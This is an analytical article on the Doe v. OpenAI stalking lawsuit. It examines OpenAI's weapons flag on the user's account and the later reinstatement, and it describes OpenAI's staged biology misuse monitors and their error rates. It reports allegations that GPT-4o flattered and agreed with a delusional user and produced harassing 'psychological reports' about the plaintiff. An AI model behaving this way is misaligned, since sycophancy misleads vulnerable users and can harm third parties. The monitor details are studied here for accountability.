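# The "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag and the restored ChatGPT account in Doe v. OpenAI

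## What is the lawsuit, and what evidence is public?

*Doe v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit over how OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, handled one customer's account. A San Francisco woman filed it under the pseudonym Jane Doe in San Francisco Superior Court on April 9, 2026 (case CGC-26-635725). The customer is her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. She alleges that he used ChatGPT for months to stalk and harass her. He is not a party to the suit, and the court papers call him only "the user".

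Doe alleges that an automated safety system at OpenAI flagged the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in late August 2025, and that OpenAI deactivated the account but restored his access a day later. She also alleges that the company then disregarded warnings that he was dangerous, including one she sent in November. The *Complaint* (2026), written by Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, makes six legal claims based on these events, including negligence. Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026.

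Doe names five defendants. OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that governs the group. OpenAI OpCo, LLC runs ChatGPT and managed the user's paid "Pro" subscription, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the underlying technology. OpenAI Group PBC was formed on October 28, 2025, two months after the reinstatement, so Doe sues it as the successor to the earlier for-profit companies. The fifth is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

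Doe's lawyers at Edelson PC write in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that she is using a pseudonym to limit the risk of further threats from the user, and that they have given both names to OpenAI privately. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, pointed out in *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026) that plaintiffs in injury suits normally use their own names. Because of the pseudonym, the lawyers also redacted the exhibits heavily, and in some emails the redactions hide who wrote to whom.

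### The user, ChatGPT and the harassment

Doe says that after months of heavy ChatGPT use, the user became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o, the model he was using, called his work a "remarkable breakthrough". The firm also alleges that when the medical industry ignored him, the model's replies encouraged him to think that powerful forces were watching him and treated helicopters near his home as surveillance.

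His own emails support part of this. They are among the exhibits to *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026), a sworn statement she gave on the day she sued. On August 2, 2025, he wrote to her that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" but now scored him "as a level 10 in sanity", a change he credited to "thousands of hours" of input. If he described the chats accurately, ChatGPT contradicted him at first and later agreed with him.

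Other passages in the same exhibit fit the complaint less well. On July 13 he said his "existential fear" for his life began in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The complaint uses the phrase "natural to look over your shoulder" to describe GPT-4o's effect on him, but in his August 2 email it is his own remark about how much revenue his work threatened. He may have picked it up from ChatGPT, but none of the filed emails shows that. The public evidence more strongly supports the claim that ChatGPT deepened his beliefs than any claim that it created them.

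Doe swears that in July she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and get help. In her July 28 email, she recommended an outside perspective, but she also told him to "use the tool you trust" and supplied a prompt for ChatGPT to analyze one of his messages for signs of disturbed thinking. He answered that she had sent him an evaluation prompt before and that he had "modified it, used it, and improved it". The psychological reports that followed may therefore have grown out of her attempt to get him to examine his own thinking. That would explain their odd clinical format, though it would not excuse what he allegedly did with them.

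According to the complaint, ChatGPT generated dozens of these reports about Doe, and the user sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Doe filed two as samples. "Pathology by Projection: The Diagnostic Misuse Report" presents her worries about his mental health as "covert psychological abuse". The other credits an "Analytical AI Framework" at "$3,000/hr" and names a citation style that does not exist, "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid". The lawyers quote a third report, which graded her on twelve dimensions and gave her 26 percent. Doe later told OpenAI of a score of 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26 percent.

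These printouts are the closest thing to chat logs that the public can read. One ends with an offer to produce "a PDF version for distribution", the kind of offer a chatbot makes at the end of a reply, so the user probably pasted it in unedited. But the printouts leave out his prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the content he dictated. They also carry the name ChatGPT without a model version, and the attribution to GPT-4o comes from Doe's lawyers.

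The messages turned threatening in mid-November. Doe swears that on December 31 the user left a voicemail warning that she did not have much time to avoid prison or walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he sent her and her family a message encoded in Base64, which represents data as text. The decoded message said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On January 6, 2026, he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Doe obtained an emergency protective order and says that she contemplated suicide. Her lawyers write that he used ChatGPT to encode the December message, but the paragraph of her declaration that they cite mentions only his instruction to "paste it into any AI" to decode it.

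### Why critics called GPT-4o sycophantic

A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them when it should correct them. OpenAI conceded part of the allegation before Doe sued. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable", and that August it acknowledged that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Edelson PC blames OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. In the 2022 version, OpenAI instructed the model to reject a user's false premises. The firm alleges that by GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI had dropped that rule and was telling the model to stay in the conversation.

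OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing lower traffic. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, which was that executives had admitted internally that they did not have the model's harmful effects under control. The same article describes research from MIT and the University of Washington in which even an idealized, perfectly rational user could spiral into false beliefs with a chatbot that kept agreeing. This makes Doe's account of the chats more plausible, but it is evidence about the model in general, not about what GPT-4o wrote to this user.

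### The criminal case

Police arrested the user in January 2026, less than two weeks after the last of those texts. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. Edelson PC does not identify the targets of the alleged threat or assault. He also faced a separate arrest warrant for misdemeanor electronic harassment and stalking, which sounds closer to the conduct Doe describes.

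The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, meaning that he could not understand the proceedings or help with his own defense. Such a finding does not decide guilt. The court committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail, and on April 8 the court dismissed the felony charges without a trial and ordered his release. Edelson PC's application cites a declaration by one of the firm's own lawyers for this account. Doe herself swears only to her "understanding" that he had been arrested and then ordered released. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he left a mental health facility, whereas the lawyers attribute his release to the state's delay in moving him to one.

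### How much each source can prove

A complaint is the document that opens a civil case. In it, the plaintiff sets out the facts she expects to prove and the law she thinks entitles her to a remedy. Doe pleads whatever is outside her own experience "upon information and belief", which means that she believes it but did not witness it. No judge or jury has weighed the allegations when a complaint is filed, and any findings come only after one has heard evidence from both sides.

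Doe's lawyers write in the complaint's second footnote that she "does not have direct access to the user's chat logs". They worked from the ChatGPT reports and letters the user sent her, his descriptions of his chats, his emails with OpenAI, and the changes she saw in him. She knows about the flag only because he had started blind-copying her on emails that had nothing to do with her, including his correspondence with OpenAI. She says in her declaration that she is familiar with "many" of his chats, but those are chats he chose to send.

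OpenAI's own emails are the best public evidence of what happened to the account. Doe filed copies of the messages in which the company rejected the user's appeal, restored his access and answered her report. The copies reached the court through a chain of forwarded emails, but the wording is OpenAI's, and the company's first press statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), did not dispute them. The emails show what OpenAI told people and when, but they contain almost no explanation of its decisions.

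The user's emails are good evidence of his state of mind and of what OpenAI's staff received. They are much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to him, because the only witness is the user himself, who was delusional according to Doe's own allegations.

Doe's declaration, which she signed under penalty of perjury, is the best source on the voicemails and texts because she received them. On its own, it is weak evidence of OpenAI's conduct. For example, she swears that the company "evidently took no action" on her report, but she infers this from later messages suggesting that the user still had access.

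Some of the most widely repeated statements about the case are lawyers' inferences, which deserve the least weight. According to the complaint, a human "safety" team member reviewed the account and decided to restore it. OpenAI's reinstatement email mentions no reviewer. A person may well have made the decision, but the public exhibits do not establish it. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), an outside attorney nonetheless called the reinstatement a decision "made by a human being with full information".

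The complaint also alleges that two conversations, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", were in the account at the time of that review. The evidence is a screenshot that the user sent Doe on or about September 25, almost four weeks after the reinstatement. The conversations could be older than the screenshot, but it doesn't show whether they existed when the review took place. The titles also don't show what the chats contained. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) says the second probably refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, but calls this reading guesswork. It is a good guess, because a list of files that the user emailed to OpenAI includes a paper on that subject.

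### Timeline, July 2025 to April 2026

| Date | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 13, 2025 | The user tells Doe he has feared for his life since February 2022 | User's email |
| July 28 | Doe urges him to seek an outside perspective and sends a prompt for ChatGPT | Doe's email |
| August 2 | He replies that ChatGPT scores him "level 10 in sanity" | User's email |
| August 28 | OpenAI deactivates his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal | OpenAI's emails |
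| August 29 | OpenAI restores his access | OpenAI's email |
| August 31 to early September | He and OpenAI's support staff exchange emails about his Pro subscription | Both sides' emails |
| About September 25 | He sends Doe the screenshot with the two conversation titles | Screenshot; date from Edelson PC |
| November 13 | Doe sends OpenAI her Notice of Abuse | Doe's email |
| November 14 | OpenAI's support staff reply | OpenAI's email |
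| November 15 to January 6, 2026 | The user leaves voicemails and sends the encoded message and the last text | Doe |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him; prosecutors charge four felony counts | Edelson PC |
| April 8 | The criminal court dismisses the charges and orders his release | Edelson PC |
| April 8 or 9 | OpenAI suspends the account: on April 8 by its own account, while Doe's lawyers date its agreement to do so to April 9 | Bloomberg Government; Edelson PC |
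| April 9 | Doe sues | Edelson PC |
| April 13 | A judge orders OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17 | Bloomberg Government |

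## What happened to the account in late August 2025?

Based on the filed emails, OpenAI almost certainly deactivated the user's account on or about August 28, 2025, and reversed the decision the next day. It is less clear when he could log in again and whether anyone at OpenAI looked at his chats before restoring his access.

### The emails in order

OpenAI first sent the user a deactivation notice, which Edelson PC quotes in the complaint. OpenAI told him that it had identified "ongoing activity" that broke its usage policies and was ending his access immediately. The only category it gave was "Mass Casualty Weapons." The exhibits to Doe's declaration contain only an undated fragment of the notice, copied into one of the user's replies, so its full wording and exact date come from the complaint. Both seem reliable, because the user complained about the same accusation in his own emails and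 OpenAI's rejection of his appeal is dated August 28.

The user appealed at once, according to Edelson PC. The text of the appeal is not public. OpenAI tells customers to appeal through a link in the notification email or, if they can't find that email, through a web form. In a later message he complained about the "33 min technical review of my first appeal". OpenAI's rejection is time-stamped 1:44 PM, so if his figure is correct, he appealed at about 1:11 PM, some time after OpenAI blocked him.

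In the rejection, OpenAI wrote that it had made its decision "after carefully reviewing your account" and would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". Doe's exhibit includes only the last page of a seven-page printout with the subject line "All my work GONE in a FLASH". The other six pages may well contain the original notice and OpenAI's acknowledgment of the first appeal. Edelson PC explains the redactions in its application for a temporary restraining order, but not the missing pages.

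OpenAI reversed its decision at 12:13 PM on August 29, twenty-two and a half hours after the rejection. "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access," it wrote. It apologized for any inconvenience and told the user that he "should now have uninterrupted access". It did not explain what had changed or why it had reopened the case.

OpenAI may have restored the account because the user appealed again. In his reply, he thanked the company for "enabling account after my second appeal". He also asked for the exact words that had triggered the deactivation and guessed at one, which ChatGPT had chosen. Edelson PC never mentions a second appeal, and writes in the complaint only that OpenAI upheld the deactivation and then changed its mind. If the user did appeal twice, the reversal looks less arbitrary, because OpenAI may have had something new to consider. He wrote in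 September that he had given the company documents to corroborate his side, but the exhibits don't show when he sent them or whether anyone opened them.

The next email seems out of place because OpenAI sent it at 2:33 PM on August 29, more than two hours after the reinstatement. It acknowledged receiving an appeal and told the user that OpenAI's team was "currently reviewing the details". Edelson PC quotes the same wording but dates it to August 28, between the first appeal and the rejection. OpenAI may have sent an identical acknowledgment that day, but the exhibits include only the later one. All of these emails share a case number, so the number doesn't help explain the timing. Sharing a number appears to be normal. *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists one number for both another customer's deactivation notice and the acknowledgment.

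The printouts do not show time zones, so the apparent order of the two August 29 emails could be wrong. That would require the acknowledgment's timestamp to be in a time zone more than two hours and twenty minutes ahead of the reinstatement's, as Eastern time is ahead of Pacific. Both timestamps come from the lines that an email program inserts above a quoted message, in replies the user wrote within days of each other, and nothing in them suggests that he had changed time zones. OpenAI's system may also have sent the acknowledgment late.

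More likely, he appealed again on the afternoon of August 29 because he still could not get into his account. This acknowledgment may also be for the "second appeal" he thanked OpenAI for. In that case, OpenAI had announced the reinstatement before that appeal arrived, and something else prompted the reversal.

The complaint matches the emails on the main events. It differs from them, or from itself, on several details:

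| Point | Edelson PC's complaint | Doe's exhibits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of appeals | One | The user refers to a first and a second |
| Acknowledgment of the appeal | August 28, before the rejection | The only copy is from August 29, after the reinstatement |
| Time until reinstatement | "Two days" in one heading, "one day" in the next | OpenAI's email came the day after the rejection |
| What he lacked after August 29 | His Pro subscription | He reported that he was "still blocked" |
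| How he got Pro back | OpenAI restored it | He wrote that he bought it again |
| Gap between reinstatement and Notice of Abuse | "Nearly two months" | Almost eleven weeks |

### When did he get back in?

According to Edelson PC, the user could use ChatGPT again from August 29 and was angry only because OpenAI had not yet restored his Pro subscription. His reply to the reinstatement email fits this reasonably well, although he wrote that he "still can NOT work". He asked OpenAI to "Turn back on my PRO account" and called the account "functionally disabled or neutered", as a heavy user might after losing the paid version.

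His next message fits the complaint less well. He wrote that more than 48 hours had passed since OpenAI blocked him and that "I am still blocked." He included an error page with the code "account_deactivated". According to OpenAI's help page *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, this error means that either the customer deleted the account or OpenAI deactivated it. A missing Pro subscription would not explain the error.

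He sent that message between August 30, if 48 hours really had passed, and 7:23 PM on August 31, when OpenAI's support staff answered. OpenAI had told him roughly one to two days earlier that his access was back.

There are innocent explanations. The error page has no time on it, so he could have saved it before the reinstatement. He could also have been trying the wrong account. He had asked why OpenAI removed his access from "this particular account", which suggests that he had others, and the support reply advised him to check that he was logged into the right one. But that advice looks like stock advice. The reply treated his trouble as a problem with Pro and did not mention the error he had sent.

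In an email dated a Tuesday, most likely September 2, he described a framework he had invented after regaining the account and put his delay at 48 hours. His messages suggest that he lost access for about two days or slightly more, while the reinstatement email alone would suggest about one. He isn't a reliable narrator, and he had a reason to exaggerate because, according to Edelson PC, he was demanding a "monetary credit". Still, the error page is more specific than an ordinary complaint about a downgraded subscription, and a third appeal on August 29 would make sense if he was locked out. Although the "two days" in the complaint's heading reads like a drafting slip, it may be closer to his experience than the "one day" below it.

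The September email also contradicts the allegation that OpenAI "restored his full Pro access". The user wrote that he "re-purchased my pro account for the time that was not returned". The wording is unclear, and OpenAI may have returned part of what he had already paid for, but he evidently bought something. The difference matters because restoring Pro may have involved a decision by OpenAI's staff to give a recently flagged user the company's premium service, while a purchase could have gone through the ordinary payment page without any of them noticing.

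An extra day or so without access makes little difference to Doe's claims of harm, because the threats she describes began in November. But it means OpenAI was still dealing with complaints about the account on August 31, after it had apologized and supposedly closed the matter.

### Did a person make the decision?

According to Edelson PC, the employee who allegedly reviewed the account decided that the deactivation was a "mistake". That word isn't in any of OpenAI's filed emails, although the quotation marks make it look like the company's. OpenAI wrote "incorrectly deactivated". In the filed correspondence about the account, "mistake" is the user's word, from his demand that OpenAI "fix YOUR mistake".

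The complaint mentions the reviewer only in its opening summary. When the lawyers go through the reinstatement email by email, they attribute the reversal to "OpenAI", and later they describe it more loosely as one of two "human decisions". Their application for the restraining order, filed a day after the complaint, doesn't mention a reviewer either. In it, Edelson PC asked for OpenAI's internal communications about the flag and the reinstatement, and told the court that Doe had no other way to get them. The lawyers therefore seem to have inferred the review rather than seen a record of it.

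News coverage does not supply the missing information. Bloomberg Government repeated the claim after the April 13 hearing but attributed it to the lawsuit. In a statement Bloomberg Government quoted three days earlier, OpenAI's spokesperson discussed suspending the user's accounts in 2026 but did not address the 2025 reversal.

OpenAI's own wording is weak evidence that people were involved. When it acknowledged the appeal, OpenAI wrote that "our team" might need time to "complete the investigation". Edelson PC argues that this represented that OpenAI would conduct an actual review, which is a fair reading of the text. But the acknowledgment, the rejection and the reinstatement all read like templates, sent from a no-reply address and signed "The OpenAI team".

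The rejection was almost certainly a form letter. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a July 2026 rejection with nearly the same two sentences, including "carefully reviewing your account". OpenAI told this customer that it was upholding a "warning", although the customer says it had deactivated the account completely. If the post is accurate, OpenAI used that phrase in an email that misstated the account's status. This is one unverified report from almost a year later, so it can't show how OpenAI handled appeals in August 2025. But it is a good reason not to put much weight on the word "carefully", which Edelson PC cites to support its allegation that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the danger.

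The 33 minutes are also consistent with either human or automated review. A person could skim a few flagged conversations in that time. A program could finish in seconds, and the result could then wait in a queue.

The reversal itself is better evidence of human involvement. OpenAI had told the user that it would not consider another appeal, and a purely automatic process would presumably have kept to that, so someone probably intervened. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection followed by an assessment of the flagged account, and a second review of the result would be consistent with that process.

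But someone could have restored the account without reading this user's conversations. OpenAI has at least once suspended many accounts in error and restored them together. A forum reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* refers to a "mass suspension event" in 2026 and a "broader fix" for the affected accounts, and says that any account still suspended probably needs "an individual review". If a faulty classifier had flagged a batch of accounts in August 2025, an engineer could have reversed all the suspensions without opening a single chat. The exhibits show no sign that this happened, and OpenAI's reinstatement email begins by thanking the user for contacting support, which fits a response to his appeal somewhat better. An individual review is therefore the better guess, though it is unconfirmed.

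How much the reviewer saw matters more than whether there was a reviewer. A reviewer might have checked only the passages that triggered the flag and concluded that they had nothing to do with weapons. That could have been careless, but reading about real people the user was stalking and restoring his access anyway would be a different failure. Edelson PC alleges something close to this second failure. It says the account under review contained chat logs naming his targets, though the firm had not seen those logs.

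### Did OpenAI withdraw the finding or only the penalty?

Edelson PC also argues from the wording of the reinstatement email. OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but it did not say that the user had followed its rules on weapons. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI reversed the deactivation but not its finding about his conduct. If they are right, OpenAI knowingly returned ChatGPT to someone it still believed had used it for mass-casualty weapons activity.

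They are right about what the email omits, but their conclusion doesn't follow. OpenAI had given only one reason for deactivating the account, so when it called the deactivation incorrect, the natural implication was that the reason was wrong. If OpenAI had still believed that he broke the rule but thought deactivation was too harsh, it would probably have given him a lighter penalty. The rejection quoted in *Account Deactivated* shows that OpenAI does issue warnings, at least as of 2026, but this user apparently received none. Edelson PC itself objects that OpenAI restored his account without "any warning or corrective feedback", which is more likely if OpenAI had withdrawn its finding than if the finding still stood.

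Other parts of the complaint also fit poorly with this argument. Edelson PC alleges that the reviewer thought the user was "fine to continue using ChatGPT", and that the apology strengthened the user's belief that he and ChatGPT had been right. Both allegations make more sense if OpenAI had cleared him, or at least appeared to. If the company sends the same apology to everyone it reinstates, the template may be the only reason for the missing retraction.

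The email doesn't show what OpenAI kept in its own records. The company could have told the user that it had acted incorrectly and still kept the flag, the rejected appeal and the reversal in his account history. Whoever handled Doe's Notice of Abuse in November could then have seen that OpenAI had once deactivated the user's account over weapons. If OpenAI removed the flag when it restored the account, that person may have found nothing unusual.

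## What is a "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag, and was this one right?

OpenAI has never publicly defined "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the published text of its notice to the user gives no example of what he had done wrong. The category most likely covers biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and perhaps large bombs. The flag on his account was probably a false alarm, since OpenAI called the deactivation incorrect and a weapons monitor could easily misread his main subject, breathing. But the text that set off the flag is not public, so this is uncertain.

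### What the category probably covers

In the notice, OpenAI presented the category as an area its usage policies restrict. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* lists updates on January 29 and October 29, 2025, so the January version applied in August. That version prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons, a rule broad enough to cover a homemade pistol. "Mass Casualty Weapons" looks like a narrower heading within that rule, for weapons that can kill many people at once.

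OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, also treats biological and chemical weapons as a single area of risk. A model reaches the "High" level in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High-level safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product had reached the threshold. The user's account was flagged weeks after OpenAI tightened its defenses against this kind of misuse.

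OpenAI seems to have had a separate category for ordinary violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspected Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 after detecting it with systems that scan for misuse, including the "possible furthering of violent activities". Bloomberg was describing the scans rather than quoting a list of categories, so that category could overlap with "Mass Casualty Weapons". But if OpenAI already had a label for violence, it would have had little reason to use a weapons label for threats or stalking.

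This is a problem for one of the complaint's allegations. Edelson PC describes the user's paranoia, fixation and threatening conduct toward Doe, then alleges that this conduct led OpenAI's "detection systems" to classify some of his activity as involving mass casualty weapons, without explaining how. A report that gives an ex-girlfriend a score of 26 percent is harassment, but it doesn't involve a weapon. If the category means what its name suggests, nothing Doe describes from that summer would have triggered it.

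### How OpenAI's weapons monitoring worked in August 2025

The most detailed public descriptions of OpenAI's monitoring are in two of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new products. These are *ChatGPT Agent*, from July 2025, and *GPT-5*, from August. Both use the heading "biological and chemical", but the monitoring they describe is for biology.

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts on a threat model, and used it to sort biological content into levels of danger. "Biological weaponization" is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" is help that would meaningfully advance someone's ability to design, grow, stabilize or deploy a self-replicating agent such as a virus, even if the person wants to make a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the models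 to refuse weaponization requests and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It then added checks outside the model:

1. A fast classifier tests whether a piece of text is about biology. It scans the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the model's final answers.
2. If the text is about biology, the system passes it to a slower reasoning model, which works out where the response falls among the levels of danger, if it falls anywhere.
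3. If the response is too dangerous to show, the system blocks it.
4. OpenAI also scans conversations for violations of its usage policies. It uses automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find and ban people who are trying to create one.

The first three steps control what a user can read. Only the fourth can cost him his account.

OpenAI published accuracy figures for the two automated stages:

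| Stage | What it had to tell apart | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast classifier | Biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the share of relevant material that a system catches, and precision is the share of its hits that are correct. In these tests, about 35 of every 100 hits by the reasoning monitor were wrong. OpenAI explained that it had deliberately aimed for high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

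The 35 percent figure comes from an unusually hard test of the reasoning monitor and does not show that 35 percent of weapons bans are wrong. The test included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat the safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. OpenAI did not publish the mix of harmful and harmless examples. If half had been harmful, the figures would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the harmless ones, which is far worse than anyone should expect with everyday conversations. A flag on one response is also not the same as a ban. The most important number here would be how often OpenAI's weapons-related account deactivations turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI has not published it.

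Two other sources give a little evidence about false alarms and missed threats. Before release, sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to break the ChatGPT agent safeguards. Of their 179 submissions, 25 were cases of the product being too cautious in safe conversations about biology, though some of those may have been refusals by the model rather than flags from the monitor. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, judged the defenses "moderately robust" but warned that sophisticated users might be better at getting past them. That criticism gives OpenAI a reason to accept more false alarms.

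No public document connects the user's flag to this system. The two cards cover ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's "thinking" models, but Edelson PC says the user was on GPT-4o, which neither card lists as covered by the monitor. If the firm is right and the flagged chat was with GPT-4o, something else probably flagged it. OpenAI clearly had other monitoring, since the cards mention an earlier version of the reasoning monitor and more than a year of previous work on these safeguards.

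But the user may not have used only GPT-4o. He paid for the Pro subscription, and two titles in the file list that Doe filed include the words "Deep Research", which is also the name of a ChatGPT research tool with its own system card. The chat logs would presumably show which model he was using when the flag appeared. Which model he used also matters for Doe's design claims, which are specifically about GPT-4o.

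The monitoring has expanded since then. In April 2026 OpenAI listed classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones, among its general tools for detecting abuse. The *GPT-5.5* system card, from the same month, covers biological and chemical safeguards and, for cybersecurity, a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual users. By mid-2026, according to the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI was running a two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity on every conversation with GPT-5.6. The company had also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer partway through. These improvements can't show how well OpenAI judged an account in August 2025, and none of the descriptions includes a rate of wrongful bans.

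### Was the classifier secret, and is the problem widespread?

Edelson PC writes in the complaint's first footnote that OpenAI "has never publicly disclosed" its "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, and that the classifier appears nowhere in the company's policies, system cards or other safety documents. The firm seems to be right about the name, since OpenAI's descriptions of its biological monitoring do not use it.

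Before it flagged this user, however, OpenAI had publicly explained how it screened for biological weapons, reported roughly how accurate the screening was, and said that it banned people for trying to make such weapons. Edelson PC also assumes that the label belongs to a classifier, but in the notice OpenAI named a type of prohibited activity, which several programs or a human reviewer could have assigned.

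The lawyers also argue that a dedicated flag "strongly suggests" that mass-casualty-weapons content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT. That doesn't follow, because companies also build safeguards against rare events that would be terrible. Airports, for example, screen every bag for explosives although almost none contain any. OpenAI said it added the July 2025 safeguards because of what its models might soon be able to do, and it did not cite a large number of users asking for weapons.

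Some evidence suggests that the category includes real cases. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that keeps a database of AI incidents, recorded one in which chatbots including ChatGPT had given detailed instructions for biological weapons and toxins. According to an AI-generated summary in the entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI suspended the offending accounts. More than one account was therefore involved, but the summary doesn't include a rate, and these events came to light almost a year after the user's flag.

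No other customer appears to have posted this notice publicly. That is only weak evidence that OpenAI rarely sends it, because few people would want to reveal that a company had accused them of working on mass casualty weapons.

In the closest public case, *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a customer says OpenAI banned him after he asked GPT-5.5 Pro a single question. He doesn't quote a category for the ban. A support employee first told him this "shouldn't happen" if the question was harmless, then checked the case and said the decision was final. The thread doesn't contain enough to tell whether the question was less harmless than he claimed or OpenAI stood by a mistake.

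Another post shows how vocabulary might trigger a false alarm. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs says OpenAI deactivated their account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with the same sentence it had sent Doe's ex-boyfriend. The recruiter had been pasting in the résumés of people who test computer systems by attacking them, and blames those résumés for the flag. If that is right, a monitor treated a description of lawful work as an attempt to do harm. The story is unverified, and most people who post on OpenAI's forum after a ban say they did nothing wrong.

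### What could have set off this flag?

The user had a similar theory. In his reply to the reinstatement email, he blamed the word "aerosolized", which he misspelled and attributed to ChatGPT.

The theory is more plausible than it may sound. Aerosolizing a substance means turning it into a mist or a cloud of fine particles. Doctors do this to deliver asthma drugs, and an attacker could do it to spread a pathogen or a nerve agent. OpenAI's tests of biological risk divide making a weapon into five stages, and aerosols could come up in the last two, formulation and release. The monitor described in the two system cards scans the model's answers as well as the user's messages, so a word that ChatGPT introduced could contribute to a flag.

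His file list fits too. It includes a paper on "Aerosol Mechanics, Airway Biology, and Training Insights" and another on how the airways adapt to "Thermal and Chemical Stimuli". Other titles refer to a fetal hypoxia "catastrophe" and to "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night". Someone who knew his theory would recognize these as claims about sleep apnea in pregnancy, but a program could classify an account that mentions aerosols, chemical exposure and hundreds of millions of suffocations as related to weapons.

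The list is imperfect evidence, though. He sent it several days after the flag and wrote that his current papers rested on a framework he had invented after getting the account back. The aerosol paper has no date, so he may have produced it after the flag. He also chose what to show OpenAI while trying to persuade it that his work was harmless, so the lack of any title about making weapons means very little. His guess about the word is better evidence in one respect. He made it before he sent the list, which suggests that aerosols had already come up in his chats.

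One word was unlikely to be enough on its own. The second stage of the published monitor is meant to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and a discussion of breathing exercises should have passed it easily. But the first stage would have sent a lot of this user's material to the second. He claimed to have put "thousands of hours" into ChatGPT, most of it apparently about lungs, metabolism and pregnancy.

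The more messages someone sends, the more likely a monitor is to flag at least one by mistake, even if its error rate is low. In an invented example, a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless biology messages, and each message has an independent chance of error. Someone who sends 200 such messages has a 0.2 percent chance of at least one false flag, while someone who sends 20,000 has a chance of about 18 percent. OpenAI's notice referred to "ongoing activity", which could mean that the user repeatedly asked for help with a weapon or that the monitor repeatedly flagged messages about the same obsession by mistake.

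The other obvious explanation is that the flag was correct. The user believed that powerful people threatened his life, and he may have asked ChatGPT about explosives, poisons or gas out of fear or anger. He might have left this out of his emails, or not thought of it as weapons research. Edelson PC cites a conversation title about violence, but it may date from after the flag.

OpenAI could also have flagged something in between. He might have asked in detail how particles of different sizes settle in the lungs, because he wanted to train people's airways. That information has medical uses but could also interest someone planning an attack. Under the published standard, it would probably still not count as "High risk dual use", which requires meaningful help with a self-replicating agent. But a cautious monitor could flag it, and a reviewer who looked at the context could reasonably clear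 it.

Of these explanations, a false alarm about the user's breathing research fits the public evidence best. It matches the subject he was working on and his immediate guess about the cause, and it would explain why OpenAI called the deactivation incorrect. The case that the flag was correct rests mostly on what he did later.

### Why most flags for a rare crime can be wrong

A false alarm would be unsurprising even if OpenAI's monitoring were excellent. In another example with invented numbers, a service has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who are trying to make a mass-casualty weapon. Its monitor catches 99 percent of these people and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else.

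| | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real offenders | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,900 | 0.01% | About 10,000 |

Only about 1 percent of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct. The monitor rarely flags an innocent account, but there are so many innocent accounts that false flags outnumber offenders by a hundred to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

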